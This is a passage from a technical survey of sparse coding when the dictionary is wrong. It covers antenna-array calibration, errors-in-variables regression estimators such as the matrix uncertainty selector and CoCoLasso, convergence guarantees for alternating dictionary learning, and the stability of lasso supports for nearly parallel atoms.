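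Calibration happens once, before the array is put to use, and needs only recordings of unknown sources:

1. Using the nominal array, a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that combines many readings estimates the source angles on a coarse grid.
2. With those angles fixed, gradient descent adjusts the gains and positions to reduce the part of the data that the selected atoms cannot explain. Each antenna must stay within a quarter wavelength of its nominal position.
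3. The next batch of recordings starts from the corrected array.

For each later measurement, the calibrated dictionary gives initial angles on the grid, which gradient descent then adjusts over a continuous range. Calibration and angle estimation are separate stages, but both minimise the same misfit.

Chatelier and colleagues prove that the data leave four quantities undetermined. Two of them, the position of the whole array and the common phase of the gains, have no effect on the estimated angles. The other two, a stretch of the array and a steady phase ramp across the gains, do affect the estimates, because changing the sines of all the source angles can offset them. Fixing the angles in step 2 selects one of these equivalent solutions, but those angles were estimated with the wrong array. The calibrated array can therefore have a small overall stretch and shift that more data of the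 same kind would not reveal.

The simulations used 16 antennas displaced by up to an eighth of a wavelength, with random errors in gain and phase. Each of the 500 calibration recordings had five sources and 100 readings. After calibration, the continuous method was more accurate than grid-based pursuit that knew the true gains and positions. This is a weak test on the standard grid of 50 angles, because rounding alone causes an error of about one degree. But the continuous method starting from 50 angles also matched or outperformed pursuit on a grid of 1,000 angles. Its accuracy hardly changed as the gain errors and displacements increased, even when the displacements approached the quarter-wavelength limit.

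When the source angles during calibration were known, one recording was enough to match a method that had the true array parameters. When the angles were unknown, more recordings improved the results, but the errors in the estimated positions and phases stopped falling at high signal-to-noise ratios. Chatelier and colleagues then supplied the true positions and gains of two antennas, which in principle removes all four ambiguities. This worked as expected with known angles, but with unknown angles it increased the position error, because the scale set by the two antennas conflicted with the scale implied by the slightly wrong angles from step 1.

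## Regression with mismeasured predictors

Calibration estimates each unknown gain. When every entry of the dictionary has its own random error, there are too many errors to estimate individually, but a method can still calculate and remove their average effect. Statisticians call this problem regression with errors in variables.

A regression relates an outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure, to a set of predictors, such as the activity of thousands of genes. With m observations and n predictors, the model is

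y = Xβ + e

The matrix X plays the part of the true dictionary, with one column per predictor and one row per observation, and the coefficient vector β is the code. The analyst sees only

Z = X + E

where E contains the measurement errors, so Z is the working dictionary.

### A smaller effect and a false one

Take two predictors with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The outcome equals the first predictor, so β = (1, 0), and there is no additive noise. The analyst measures the second predictor exactly but the first with an independent error of variance 0.25. With unlimited data, least squares solves

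1.25·b₁ + 0.5·b₂ = 1

0.5·b₁ + b₂ = 0.5

The left-hand sides contain the variances and covariance of the measured predictors, and the right-hand sides contain their covariances with the outcome. The measurement error changes only the first variance, from 1 to 1.25, but this changes both coefficients in the solution, from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.125).

Statisticians call the shrinkage of the first coefficient attenuation. The second predictor gets a nonzero coefficient because it is correlated with the true value of the first, so it helps correct for the error in the first measurement. More data do not help, because the estimates converge to 0.75 and 0.125.

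These coefficients are the best ones for predicting the outcome from the measured values. Their mean squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the true coefficients. Measurement error matters when the goal is to recover the true coefficients or their support.

The analyst may not be able to detect the measurement error from the data. If all the variables are Gaussian, error-free predictors with coefficients 0.75 and 0.125 and additive noise of variance 0.1875 would produce data with the same distribution. The analyst therefore needs outside information about E.

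### Why the lasso selects too many predictors

Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2010), in *Sparse Recovery Under Matrix Uncertainty*, found the lasso and the closely related Dantzig selector "extremely unstable" at recovering the support, even when the measurement errors are very small. The Dantzig selector minimises ‖b‖₁ among codes b for which no predictor's average product with the residual exceeds a tolerance ε:

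‖Zᵀ(y − Zb)/m‖_∞ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. Lasso solutions satisfy the same condition with ε = λ, if the lasso's squared misfit is also divided by m.

With exact measurements, the residual at the true code is e. Its average product with each predictor is close to zero when m is large, so the true code satisfies the condition even with a small ε. With Z in place of X, the residual at the true code is e − Eβ, and Z is correlated with Eβ because Z contains E. In the example, the average product for the first predictor is −0.25, however many observations there are. If ε is below 0.25, the true code violates the condition, and the method must return a different code, often with extra predictors.

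A larger penalty can remove the false predictor. With unlimited data, the lasso drops it once λ reaches 1/6, and the first coefficient is then 0.67. With exact measurements, any positive λ would be enough. The required penalty grows with the true coefficient, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. If that coefficient were 10, λ would have to be at least 1.67.

### A tolerance that grows with the code

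Rosenbaum and Tsybakov's solution is to let the tolerance depend on each candidate code. Suppose first that there is no additive noise and that no entry of E exceeds δ in absolute value. At the true code the misfit is y − Zβ = −Eβ. Each of its entries is a sum of errors multiplied by coefficients, so it is at most δ‖β‖₁. The matrix uncertainty selector, or MU selector, therefore solves

minimise ‖b‖₁ subject to ‖y − Zb‖_∞ ≤ δ‖b‖₁

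The true code always satisfies this constraint, and the analyst does not need to know its size.

The proof of the error bound has two steps. First, the inferred code β̂ fits the data to within δ‖β̂‖₁, and replacing Z with X changes the fit by at most the same amount. Since y = Xβ, the difference h = β̂ − β satisfies ‖Xh‖_∞ ≤ 2δ‖β̂‖₁. Second, ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ ‖β‖₁, so the entries of h outside the true support have an absolute sum no larger than that of the entries inside it, as in the proof for basis pursuit.

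The second step uses a restricted eigenvalue condition. It requires ‖Xh‖₂/√m to be at least κ times the length of the part of h on any 2K positions, for every h whose remaining entries have no larger an absolute sum. The result is

‖β̂ − β‖₂ ≤ (4δ/κ)·‖β‖₁

If each predictor has a mean square of 1, κ cannot exceed 1. For ten equal coefficients and δ = 0.05, the bound is then at least 63% of the code's length. The bound is zero when Z has no errors, but it does not shrink as the number of observations grows.

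With additive noise, the selector uses the Dantzig condition with a larger tolerance:

‖Zᵀ(y − Zb)/m‖_∞ ≤ (1 + δ)δ‖b‖₁ + ε

The factor 1 + δ appears because the errors can lengthen a column of Z by up to that factor. When δ is zero, the estimator is the Dantzig selector.

In the two-predictor example, a tolerance of 0.25‖b‖₁ is just enough to admit the true code, and the selector returns (0.67, 0). The support is correct, but the coefficient is even smaller than the 0.75 from least squares. The lasso gives the same answer at λ = 1/6, but the selector's tolerance scales with ‖b‖₁, so if the true coefficient were 10, it would return (6.7, 0) without retuning.

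For support recovery in general, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov discard coefficients below a threshold proportional to the tolerance. They prove that this gives the right support and signs if the coherence is below about 1/(3K) and the smallest true nonzero coefficient is large enough. Without additive noise, that coefficient must exceed 2δ‖β‖₁ by some margin. If δ = 0.05 and the nonzero coefficients are all equal, the theorem therefore covers fewer than ten of them.

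They describe the optimisation problem as convex. That is true if the coefficients cannot be negative, as in their simulations, but if they can take either sign, the growing tolerance can make the set of allowed codes non-convex.

### Clipped data and a missing stock

In one simulation, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov used 100 observations of 500 Gaussian predictors, with every active coefficient equal to 0.5. They clipped all predictor values to between −0.9 and 0.9, which changes about 37% of the entries. Averages over 100 runs were:

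| Method | Predictors selected, K = 5 | Runs with exact support, K = 5 | Squared error, K = 5 | Predictors selected, K = 10 | Runs with exact support, K = 10 | Squared error, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 97.6 | 0 | 0.32 | 98.0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Dantzig selector | 81.0 | 0 | 0.22 | 87.7 | 0 | 0.56 |
| MU selector, δ = 0.05 | 5.5 | 63 | 0.06 | 14.1 | 2 | 0.97 |
| MU selector, δ = 0.1 | 5.1 | 95 | 0.23 | 10.3 | 14 | 1.39 |

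The lasso selected almost as many predictors as there were observations, partly because the tuning rule, Mallows' C_p, is designed for good prediction. Tuning was not the only problem, since with five active predictors the Dantzig selector found the exact support in only three runs, even after small coefficients were discarded using a threshold based on the true values.

Rosenbaum and Tsybakov write that the MU selector is better on every error measure and at every sparsity level. At K = 10, however, its coefficient error is better only with δ = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, which gave an error of 0.31 but selected about 32 predictors. A larger δ selects fewer irrelevant predictors but shrinks the coefficients more.

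The simulation also does not test the theorem. The largest of 50,000 Gaussian values is usually above 4, so clipping causes errors of more than 3, far above δ = 0.1. The value of δ was chosen by plotting the number of selected predictors against δ and looking for the point where the curve flattens.

They also tried to identify the stocks in a portfolio from its daily returns, using data on 491 companies over the 251 trading days of 2007. They replaced the data for one stock in the portfolio with zeros, so the dictionary lacked a true atom. For a portfolio of Boeing and Ford with Ford missing, the MU selector returned Boeing and General Motors. For a portfolio of Boeing and Coca-Cola with Coca-Cola missing, it returned Boeing and Pepsico. The lasso and the Dantzig selector returned more than 20 stocks each time.

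### Removing the average effect

The MU selector allows for the worst possible errors of size δ. If the errors are random with mean zero, most of their effects cancel over many observations. The term EᵀE/m does not cancel, because its average is the covariance matrix of the errors, Σ_E, which has positive diagonal entries. These entries produce the extra 0.25 in the example.

Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2011), in *Improved Matrix Uncertainty Selector*, remove that term. If the errors in different predictors are uncorrelated, Σ_E is a diagonal matrix of error variances, and they change the constraint to

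‖Zᵀ(y − Zb)/m + Σ_E·b‖_∞ ≤ μ‖b‖₁ + τ

The tolerances μ and τ now have to cover only random fluctuations, which shrink roughly as 1/√m. This compensated MU selector can therefore approach the true code as more data are collected, even if the measurements don't become more accurate.

In simulations with 10% of the predictor values missing and the same tolerance of δ = 0.1, compensation raised the number of exactly recovered supports from 58 to 88 out of 100 with five active predictors, and from 1 to 11 with ten. But compensation also needs a nonzero tolerance. With δ = 0 and five active predictors, it raised the squared error from 0.15 to 0.36.

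Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-Dimensional Regression with Noisy and Missing Data*, correct the lasso itself. Apart from a constant, its objective depends on the data only through the matrix XᵀX/m and the vector Xᵀy/m. Loh and Wainwright replace these with

Γ = ZᵀZ/m − Σ_E and γ = Zᵀy/m

and minimise ½bᵀΓb − γᵀb + λ‖b‖₁. The vector γ needs no correction because the measurement errors are independent of the outcome. In the example, subtracting 0.25 from the first variance restores the original equations, and their solution is (1, 0).

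Subtracting too little corrects only part of the error, and subtracting too much overcorrects. For example, subtracting 0.15 gives (0.88, 0.06), and subtracting 0.35 gives (1.15, −0.08).

### A non-convex problem that gradient descent can solve

When there are more predictors than observations, subtracting Σ_E can leave the objective without a minimum. The matrix ZᵀZ/m has rank at most m, so with 100 observations, 500 predictors and the same error variance σ² in each predictor, at least 400 of its eigenvalues are zero. Subtracting Σ_E turns these into −σ². The objective then curves downwards in at least 400 directions and falls without limit along them, because the quadratic term eventually outweighs the penalty. Loh and Wainwright therefore also limit ‖b‖₁, which ensures that a minimum exists. The problem is still non-convex, so gradient descent might in principle stop at a poor local solution.

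Their analysis shows why this does not happen with enough data. With high probability, every vector h satisfies

hᵀΓh ≥ α‖h‖₂² − τ‖h‖₁²

where α is half the smallest eigenvalue of the true predictors' covariance matrix and τ is of order log(n)/m. The left-hand side can be negative only if ‖h‖₁²/‖h‖₂² exceeds α/τ. For a vector with k nonzero entries this ratio is at most k, so the directions of downward curvature involve at least α/τ predictors, a number that grows almost in proportion to m.

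Loh and Wainwright prove that the difference h between the estimate and the true code satisfies ‖h‖₁ ≤ 8√K·‖h‖₂, which limits how widely h can be spread across its entries. The objective's curvature along h is therefore at least (α − 64Kτ)‖h‖₂², which is positive once m is large compared with K·log(n). As a result, all the global minima lie close to the true code.

Their algorithm, projected gradient descent, steps downhill and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the limit on ‖b‖₁. The estimate's distance from any global minimum shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is about as small as the statistical error, after which further steps would make little difference. In one test with noisy predictors and one with missing values, runs from ten random starting points all converged to the same solution.

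The coefficient error is at most of order

(σ_E + σ_e)·‖β‖₂·√(K·log(n)/m)

where σ_E and σ_e are the standard deviations of the measurement errors and the additive noise, and the constant depends on the predictors' covariance. The bound still grows with the code, as expected for a disturbance Eβ. But four times as many observations halve it. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 predictors, the error curves nearly coincided when Loh and Wainwright plotted them against m/(K·log n), as the formula predicts.

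### Restoring convexity

Datta and Zou (2015), in *CoCoLasso for High-Dimensional Error-in-Variables Regression*, avoid the non-convex problem by replacing Γ with the nearest matrix with no negative eigenvalues. They measure distance by the largest difference between corresponding entries. This leaves an ordinary lasso problem, which standard software can solve without a limit on ‖b‖₁.

Replacing Γ with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues at most doubles the distance from XᵀX/m. Because XᵀX/m itself has no negative eigenvalues, the replacement is at least as close to Γ as XᵀX/m is, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality.

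Datta and Zou prove that CoCoLasso eventually finds the correct support and signs. The proof assumes the usual lasso condition, that the active predictors do not explain any inactive one too well. It also assumes that m grows faster than K²·log(n). They call their error bounds comparable to Loh and Wainwright's, but the CoCoLasso penalty λ must grow in proportion to K, so for K equal coefficients the CoCoLasso bound is larger by a factor of about √K.

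They also point out a problem with choosing λ by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and measures its predictions on the rest. With mismeasured predictors, this favours codes that predict well from Z, such as (0.75, 0.125) in the example. Their corrected cross-validation applies the same matrix correction to the held-out data.

In simulations with 100 observations, 250 predictors and true coefficients of 3, 1.5 and 2, CoCoLasso had a lower median prediction error than Loh and Wainwright's method. For predictors whose correlation falls off with distance in the list, the medians were:

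| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Prediction error, CoCoLasso | Prediction error, non-convex | False predictors, CoCoLasso | False predictors, non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.66 | 4.13 | 11 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 5.80 | 6.91 | 11 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 8.49 | 10.92 | 10 | 0 |

CoCoLasso found all three true predictors at every noise level, while the non-convex method found only two at the higher levels. But CoCoLasso also selected many more false predictors. The comparison does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of its tuning, because Datta and Zou used corrected cross-validation for CoCoLasso and ordinary cross-validation for the non-convex method.

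### How small the error can be

The bound for the compensated MU selector grows with ‖β‖₁, while Loh and Wainwright's grows with ‖β‖₂, which is smaller by a factor of √K when the coefficients are equal. Belloni, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2016), in *Linear and Conic Programming Estimators in High-Dimensional Errors-in-variables Models*, show how to get the smaller bound without knowing anything about the code. Their conic estimator minimises ‖b‖₁ + λt subject to

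‖Zᵀ(y − Zb)/m + Σ_E·b‖_∞ ≤ μt + τ and ‖b‖₂ ≤ t

This is the compensated selector with a tolerance that follows the Euclidean length of the code. Bounding each error separately gives a disturbance proportional to ‖β‖₁. But independent errors partly cancel within each observation, so the standard deviation of an entry of Eβ is only σ_E‖β‖₂. The problem is convex, and the coefficient error is at most of order

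√(K·log(n)/m)·(‖β‖₂ + 1)

as long as K is at most a small multiple of √(m/log n). For less sparse codes, the guarantee goes back to ‖β‖₁.

Belloni and colleagues also prove that no estimator can do much better. When the predictors and errors are Gaussian, every method has an error of at least this order, with log(n/K) in place of log(n), for some K-sparse code of any given length. Some growth of the error with the signal is therefore unavoidable, even when the noise variance is known exactly.

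In their simulations, the correction recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 300 observations, 50 predictors, five coefficients of 1 and measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.45, the root-mean-square errors were 0.42 for the uncorrected Dantzig selector, 0.24 for the compensated MU selector and about 0.22 for the conic estimator. A Dantzig selector with the exact predictors had an error of 0.035. The correction removes the bias but leaves the random part of Eβ, which has a standard deviation of 0.45 × √5, or about 1.0, in each observation, compared with 0.128 for the additive noise.

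The same paper shows that, under mild assumptions, solving a single linear program gives the compensated MU selector, even though the original optimization problem can be non-convex.

### What the analyst must know

The accuracy of a correction depends on how well the analyst knows the noise covariance Σ_E. One way to estimate it is to measure each predictor twice, since the difference between the two readings has twice the error variance. Loh and Wainwright give a general formula for repeated measurements, and they prove that their error bound still holds when the analyst estimates Σ_E from m independent samples of the noise. Missing values are easier to handle, because the fraction of missing entries determines the correction, and the analyst can observe it directly. Datta and Zou see no clear way to estimate Σ_E from one noisy dataset without repeated measurements.

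*An {ℓ1,ℓ2,ℓ∞}-Regularization Approach to High-Dimensional Errors-in-variables Models* (Belloni, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov, 2014) considers an intermediate case, in which the errors have mean zero, are independent across observations and never exceed δ, but have unknown variances. The variances cannot exceed δ², so the paper adds a tolerance of δ² times the largest coefficient to the conic approach. For ten equal coefficients b and δ = 0.1, the part of the MU bound that does not shrink with more data is, up to constants, (δ + δ²)‖β‖₁ = 1.1b, and the new method reduces it to δ²b = 0.01b.

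With r = √(K·log(n)/m), the requirements and the bounds on ‖β̂ − β‖₂ compare as follows, again apart from constants:

| Method | Information about the errors in Z | Information about the code | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MU selector | Largest possible error δ | None | √K·(δ + δ²)·‖β‖₁ + r |
| Three-norm selector (2014) | Largest possible error δ, mean zero, independent rows | None | r·(‖β‖₂ + 1) + √K·δ²·‖β‖_∞ |
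| Compensated MU selector | Variance for each predictor | None | r·(‖β‖₁ + 1) |
| Loh and Wainwright | Full covariance | K and a limit on ‖β‖₂ | r·(‖β‖₂ + 1) |
| CoCoLasso | Full covariance | None | K·r·(‖β‖_∞ + 1) |
| Conic estimator | Variance for each predictor | None | r·(‖β‖₂ + 1) |

The methods that use only variances assume that errors in different predictors are uncorrelated. Every method also requires either the additive noise level or a tuning parameter in its place. According to Belloni and colleagues, the constant in Loh and Wainwright's bound may depend on β, so it is unclear whether Loh and Wainwright's method reaches the best possible rate for every code.

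### New errors and recurring errors

In regression, the code β stays the same while each observation brings new measurement errors, so the errors average out and the analyst needs to know only their covariance. When a decoder uses a fixed wrong dictionary, the dictionary error E is the same for every signal and only the code changes, so more signals do not average E out.

The covariance correction can still work for a single signal if the dictionary has many rows with independent errors, as a large random sensing matrix might. It then treats each measurement as one observation. But the errors of an off-grid sinusoid follow a smooth pattern from sample to sample, so they do not cancel across measurements.

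Unit-length atoms pose another problem for these corrections, including when they are used in dictionary learning. The corrections assume that an error is uncorrelated with the true column and therefore makes the measured column longer on average. But if the true and working atoms both have unit length, the inner product of the true atom with its error is always minus half the error's squared length. In the three-atom example, the error (0.2, −0.2) has a squared length of 0.08, and its inner product with the true atom is −0.04. The correction would subtract 0.08 from the atom's squared length, changing a correct value of 1 to 0.92. The error does change the inner product with the second atom, from 0.8 to 0.6, but subtracting variances does not correct this.

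The original MU selector needs none of these assumptions. Its guarantee holds for any fixed E whose entries are at most δ, so it also covers a dictionary with the same error for every signal. But its error bound stays proportional to δ no matter how much data there is, like the bound for basis pursuit with a perturbed matrix.

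## Coding with a dictionary that is still being learned

More signals do not average out a fixed dictionary error, but they do carry information about the true atoms, which an algorithm that is free to change the dictionary can use. Alternating dictionary learning starts from a rough dictionary and repeats two steps:

1. Infer a sparse code for every training signal with the current dictionary.
2. Hold the codes fixed and change the dictionary so that it fits the signals better.

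The three-atom example with y = (3, 4) shows one round of coding and updating the dictionary. The one-atom code leaves the residual (−0.84, 1.12). Adding a fifth of this residual to the working atom (0.8, 0.6) and rescaling the result moves the atom from 16 degrees to within 1 degree of the true atom (0.6, 0.8). An exact fit would leave no residual, so learning would stop at once, as with grid offsets.

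Each coding step uses an inexact dictionary, and the resulting errors in the codes affect the next dictionary update. A convergence proof therefore has to show that if the dictionary is close enough to the true one, the codes will be accurate enough for the update to bring it closer. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* because simple alternating methods were far outperforming the algorithms that had guarantees.

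### Recovering signs by thresholding

In the coding step, Arora and colleagues compute the inner product of the signal with every working atom and set those smaller than C/2 in magnitude to zero. Here C is an assumed lower bound on the magnitude of the nonzero coefficients, which are also assumed to be independent, with mean zero and variance 1. They avoid basis pursuit because its solution has no closed formula in terms of the dictionary and its errors are hard to analyse.

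Let δ be the largest distance between a working atom and its true atom, after matching their order and signs, and let μ be the coherence of the true dictionary. The decoder finds the correct support and signs with very high probability if

δ ≤ c/log m and K ≤ c/(μ·log m)

where c stands for small constants that the paper does not specify. The number of atoms must also be at most a constant multiple of m, and the spectral norm of D at most a constant multiple of √(n/m).

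The proof splits the inner product for atom i into two parts:

⟨d̂_i, y⟩ = ⟨d̂_i, d_i⟩·x_i + Z_i, with Z_i = Σ ⟨d̂_i, d_j⟩·x_j over the other atoms j

The first part is zero if the atom is absent and at least (1 − δ²/2)·C in size if it is present. The second part, Z_i, is cross-talk from the other active atoms. The decoder is right as long as the cross-talk stays a little below C/2.

Cross-talk has two causes, the coherence of the true atoms and the error in d̂_i. Suppose that 100 atoms are active with coefficients of 1 or −1, the coherence is 0.005 and δ is 0.04. For an absent atom, the limits are:

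| Cause of cross-talk | Worst possible signs | Standard deviation with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the true atoms | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Error in the working atom | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The threshold here is 0.5. In the worst case, every term in the sum has the same sign and the decoder adds a false atom. With random signs the terms mostly cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of √K, or 10. A mistake then requires a deviation of five standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 100,000 for each atom. The logarithms in the conditions are there because a dictionary has many atoms, and the largest of n random values is typically about √(2·log n) standard deviations. (A coherence of 0.005 also requires at least 20,000 measurements if there are twice as many atoms as measurements, so these are conditions for large problems.)

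The cancellation depends on the coefficients having mean zero. Most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, as Nelson and colleagues point out, so any cancellation there has to come from the inner products between atoms.

Correct signs are enough for the dictionary to improve, even though the coefficients still contain cross-talk. To update atom i, Arora and colleagues multiply the residual by the sign of x̂_i and average over many signals. The contributions of the other atoms have independent signs, so they largely cancel. The average moves the atom towards d_i, apart from a bias of order K/m. With nK new signals per round, up to logarithmic factors, the error shrinks geometrically until it is of order √(K/m). A modified update makes the remaining error negligible.

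The sparsity limit is less clear. According to the paper's main text, thresholding fails above this limit, but an appendix contains a proof that it works for K up to order m/log m if the support is also uniformly random and the coherence is small enough. In experiments, alternating methods do not seem to work much beyond the lower of these two limits.

### Coding by ℓ₁ minimisation

*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) analyses a loop closer to common practice, which codes each signal by basis pursuit, discards small coefficients and refits the whole dictionary by least squares. If the atoms are within ε of the truth, each coefficient is within 9Kε of its true value. Discarding coefficients below 9Kε therefore removes all wrongly selected atoms. It may also remove correct ones with small coefficients, but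 the proof still holds when this happens.

At this point the code error can be 9K times larger than the dictionary error that caused it. The next dictionary can still be better because each atom is fitted to many signals. An error in the codes contaminates an atom with parts of other atoms, but these come from random combinations and partly cancel. The refit reduces the code error by a factor of order K²/√m, which gives

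next dictionary error ≤ 25,050·μ₁·(K³/√m)·ε

Here μ₁ is equal to or slightly greater than the spectral norm of D divided by √(n/m), and is always above 1. The error at least halves each round if K is below a small multiple of m^(1/6). The starting dictionary must have an error below 1/(2,592K²) in every atom, and the isometry constant δ_2K of the true dictionary must be below 0.1.

Taken literally, the constants demand more than 2.5 billion measurements even for K = 1. The method itself is far more tolerant. In an experiment with 100 measurements, 200 atoms and three active atoms per signal, the starting dictionary had an error of 0.56, which is the sine of a 34-degree angle and about 13,000 times what the theorem allows. Five rounds reduced it to 10⁻⁶. (The experiment replaced basis pursuit with a faster iterative decoder.)

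Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, use the three-norm matrix uncertainty selector for coding. They chose it over covariance corrections because the dictionary error is fixed within each round. They measure the dictionary error by R, the largest error in any single entry. If no coefficient exceeds M in size, their bound on the error of each coefficient is

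16·R·M·(R(K + 1) + K/√m)

Every true coefficient must be at least twice this bound for the starting dictionary, so that thresholding gives the correct signs. Their theorem then has R shrinking by a factor of 7/8 per round. The stated requirements of the three papers are:

| Source | Coding step | Error allowed in the starting dictionary | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Thresholded inner products | c/log m per atom | c/(μ·log m) |
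| Agarwal and colleagues | Basis pursuit, then a threshold | 1/(2,592K²) per atom | c·m^(1/6) |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | Matrix uncertainty selector, then a threshold | 1/(4,000M²K) per entry | c·√m |

The last row appears to allow the largest dictionary error, but its bound on the code error cannot be right for atoms of unit length. If two orthogonal atoms have entries that are all ±1/√m, and both are rotated by a small angle θ in their common plane, no entry changes by more than about θ/√m, so R is about θ/√m. The same signal has a code on each pair, and the two codes can differ by about θ times their coefficients, or R·√m·M. A decoder given only one pair produces the same code whichever pair is true, so in one of the two cases its error is at least half that difference. Under the paper's other conditions, however, the bound is below 0.014·R·M. The proof uses this bound to show that the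 code's signs are correct, so it does not establish the tolerance in the table. The authors had already withdrawn a claim about random starting dictionaries, and the corrected version assumes a starting dictionary close to the true one.

Chatterji and Bartlett remark that all proofs of this kind seem to rely on identifying the coefficients' signs correctly in every round, and they ask whether that is necessary. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues relaxes this condition slightly, requiring correct signs only for the coefficients that remain after thresholding.

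### A margin for the inactive atoms

These proofs assume random codes. In *Sparsity-Based Generalization Bounds for Predictive Sparse Coding*, Mehta and Gray (2013) instead study how much the lasso code of a given signal can change when the dictionary changes. The signal need not have an exactly sparse code in either dictionary.

The condition comes from how the lasso selects atoms. At the lasso solution, the inner product between an atom and the residual has absolute value exactly λ if the atom is active and at most λ if it is inactive. An inactive atom whose value is just below λ could become active after a tiny change in the dictionary. The margin τ measures how far the inactive atoms stay below λ. Its definition allows a few borderline atoms to count as active, so K can be somewhat larger than the number of nonzero coefficients.

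The longer version, *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2012), gives the theorem in full. Let the signal have length at most 1, and let ε be the spectral norm of the dictionary error. Let α be the smallest squared singular value of any K columns of either dictionary. If

ε ≤ τ²λ/43

then the atoms outside the chosen K remain inactive, and the code changes by at most 3ε√K/(λα).

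The squared margin in the allowed error comes from the proof. A small dictionary error changes the optimal lasso objective in proportion to ε. The reconstruction D̂x̂ can then move in proportion to the square root of ε, and this movement must be smaller than the margin.

With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the theorem allows a dictionary error of only 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. For K = 10 and α = 0.5, the code then changes by at most 0.0011. A second theorem allows about 40 times as much error in this case and guarantees that the support stays the same, but it also requires every nonzero coefficient to exceed τ and every inactive atom to have the full margin.

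A user can compute the margin from the data, unlike a condition on the unknown true code. The theorem is symmetric in the two dictionaries, so the user can measure the margin with the working dictionary, and the result holds for any true dictionary within ε of it that also satisfies the condition on α. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) call the margin the encoder gap and found positive gaps for handwritten digits and small photographs coded with learned dictionaries. The gap grows with λ and K, but a larger λ can make the codes less useful, and a larger K makes it harder to keep α away from zero.

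### Two nearly parallel atoms

Suppose a signal is β times the atom d₁, and a second atom d₂ makes an angle θ with d₁. With the correct dictionary, the lasso gives d₁ the coefficient β − λ and leaves the residual λd₁. The inner product of d₂ with this residual is λ·cos θ, so the margin is

τ = λ(1 − cos θ) ≈ λθ²/2

It disappears as the atoms become parallel, and the error that the theorem allows falls as the fourth power of the angle. One can also calculate the error that actually brings in the false atom. If the working copy of d₁ tilts away from d₂ by an angle φ, then d₂ enters the code once sin φ exceeds (λ/β)·tan((θ + φ)/2). For β = 1 and λ = 0.1:

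| Angle between the atoms | Margin | Error the theorem allows | Error that adds the false atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 |
| 30° | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.028 |
| 10° | 0.0015 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.009 |
| 1° | 0.000015 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0009 |

The theorem greatly understates the tolerance here, since the real tolerance shrinks only in proportion to the angle between the atoms. The tolerance still goes to zero as the angle does. For atoms 10 degrees apart, a tilt of about half a degree is enough to add the second atom to the code.

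If both atoms are counted as active, the margin concerns only the remaining atoms, but this does not help because α can then be no larger than 1 − cos θ. At 10 degrees that limit is 0.015, which makes the bound on the change in the code at least 66 times larger than for orthogonal atoms. Even a perfectly learned dictionary can have this problem. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAE encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different supports.

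### Detecting a group but not its members

When two atoms are nearly parallel, it may be clear from the data that at least one of them is present, but not which one. Peng (2026) studies what one can conclude about a new signal in this case when the dictionary is itself an estimate, in *Honest Physical-Support Inference after Latent Dictionary Learning*.

Part of the difficulty exists even with a known dictionary. Let ρ be the inner product of the two atoms and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement. Detecting that one of the atoms is active depends on β²/σ², while telling βd₁ from βd₂ depends on β²(1 − ρ)/σ². For atoms 10 degrees apart and β = 10σ, these ratios are 100 and 1.5. It is then easy to detect that one of the atoms is active, but choosing the atom that fits better gives the wrong one about 19% of the time.

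Repeating the measurement of the new signal solves this problem if the dictionary is known. If the dictionary is learned, the directions of the individual atoms are uncertain too. Peng considers a group of atoms separated by a small distance s, N training signals, and T measurements of a new signal that combines some of the group's atoms. Three quantities have to be large, apart from constants, for a complete answer:

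| Question | Information available |
|---|---|
| Is the group active? | Tβ²/σ² |
| Which of its atoms are active, given the dictionary? | Tβ²s²/σ² |
| In which directions do those atoms point? | N·s⁶ |

Halving the separation therefore requires four times as many measurements of the new signal, but 64 times as many training signals. The variances and covariances of the training signals depend on the overall shape of the group but not on how the atoms are arranged within it. The leading effect of the arrangement on the distribution of the training signals is of order s³, and statistical information grows as the square of that effect, which gives the sixth power. Learning the arrangement depends on sparsity, because if every atom in the group were active in every training signal, with Gaussian coefficients, rotating the arrangement could leave the distribution unchanged.

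With a million training signals and s = 0.1, N·s⁶ is 1, so the training data barely begin to determine the directions. An error of order 0.1 in each atom hardly affects detection of the group, but it is as large as the distance between neighbouring atoms, so "atom 1" in one plausible dictionary may be closer to "atom 2" than to "atom 1" in another.

An analyst who treats one learned dictionary as exact will miss this uncertainty. Enough measurements of the new signal may strongly support atoms 1 and 2 of that dictionary, while another dictionary that fits the training data equally well gives those labels to different directions. More measurements of the new signal do not always resolve the conflict, because a change in the coefficients can offset a change in the atoms and leave the signal the same. When the coefficients are unequal, some changes in the atoms alter the signal, so further measurements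 can help.

Peng therefore keeps every dictionary compatible with the training data, fits the new signal with each one, and reports every set of directions that remains possible. The result may identify individual atoms or only the group, or it may leave open whether the signal came from the group or from a separate atom. The reported collection contains the true answer with a chosen probability, and no method with the same guarantee can improve on its resolution by more than a constant factor. The analysis assumes that the group's membership and the separation s are known, and it does not provide an efficient algorithm for large dictionaries.

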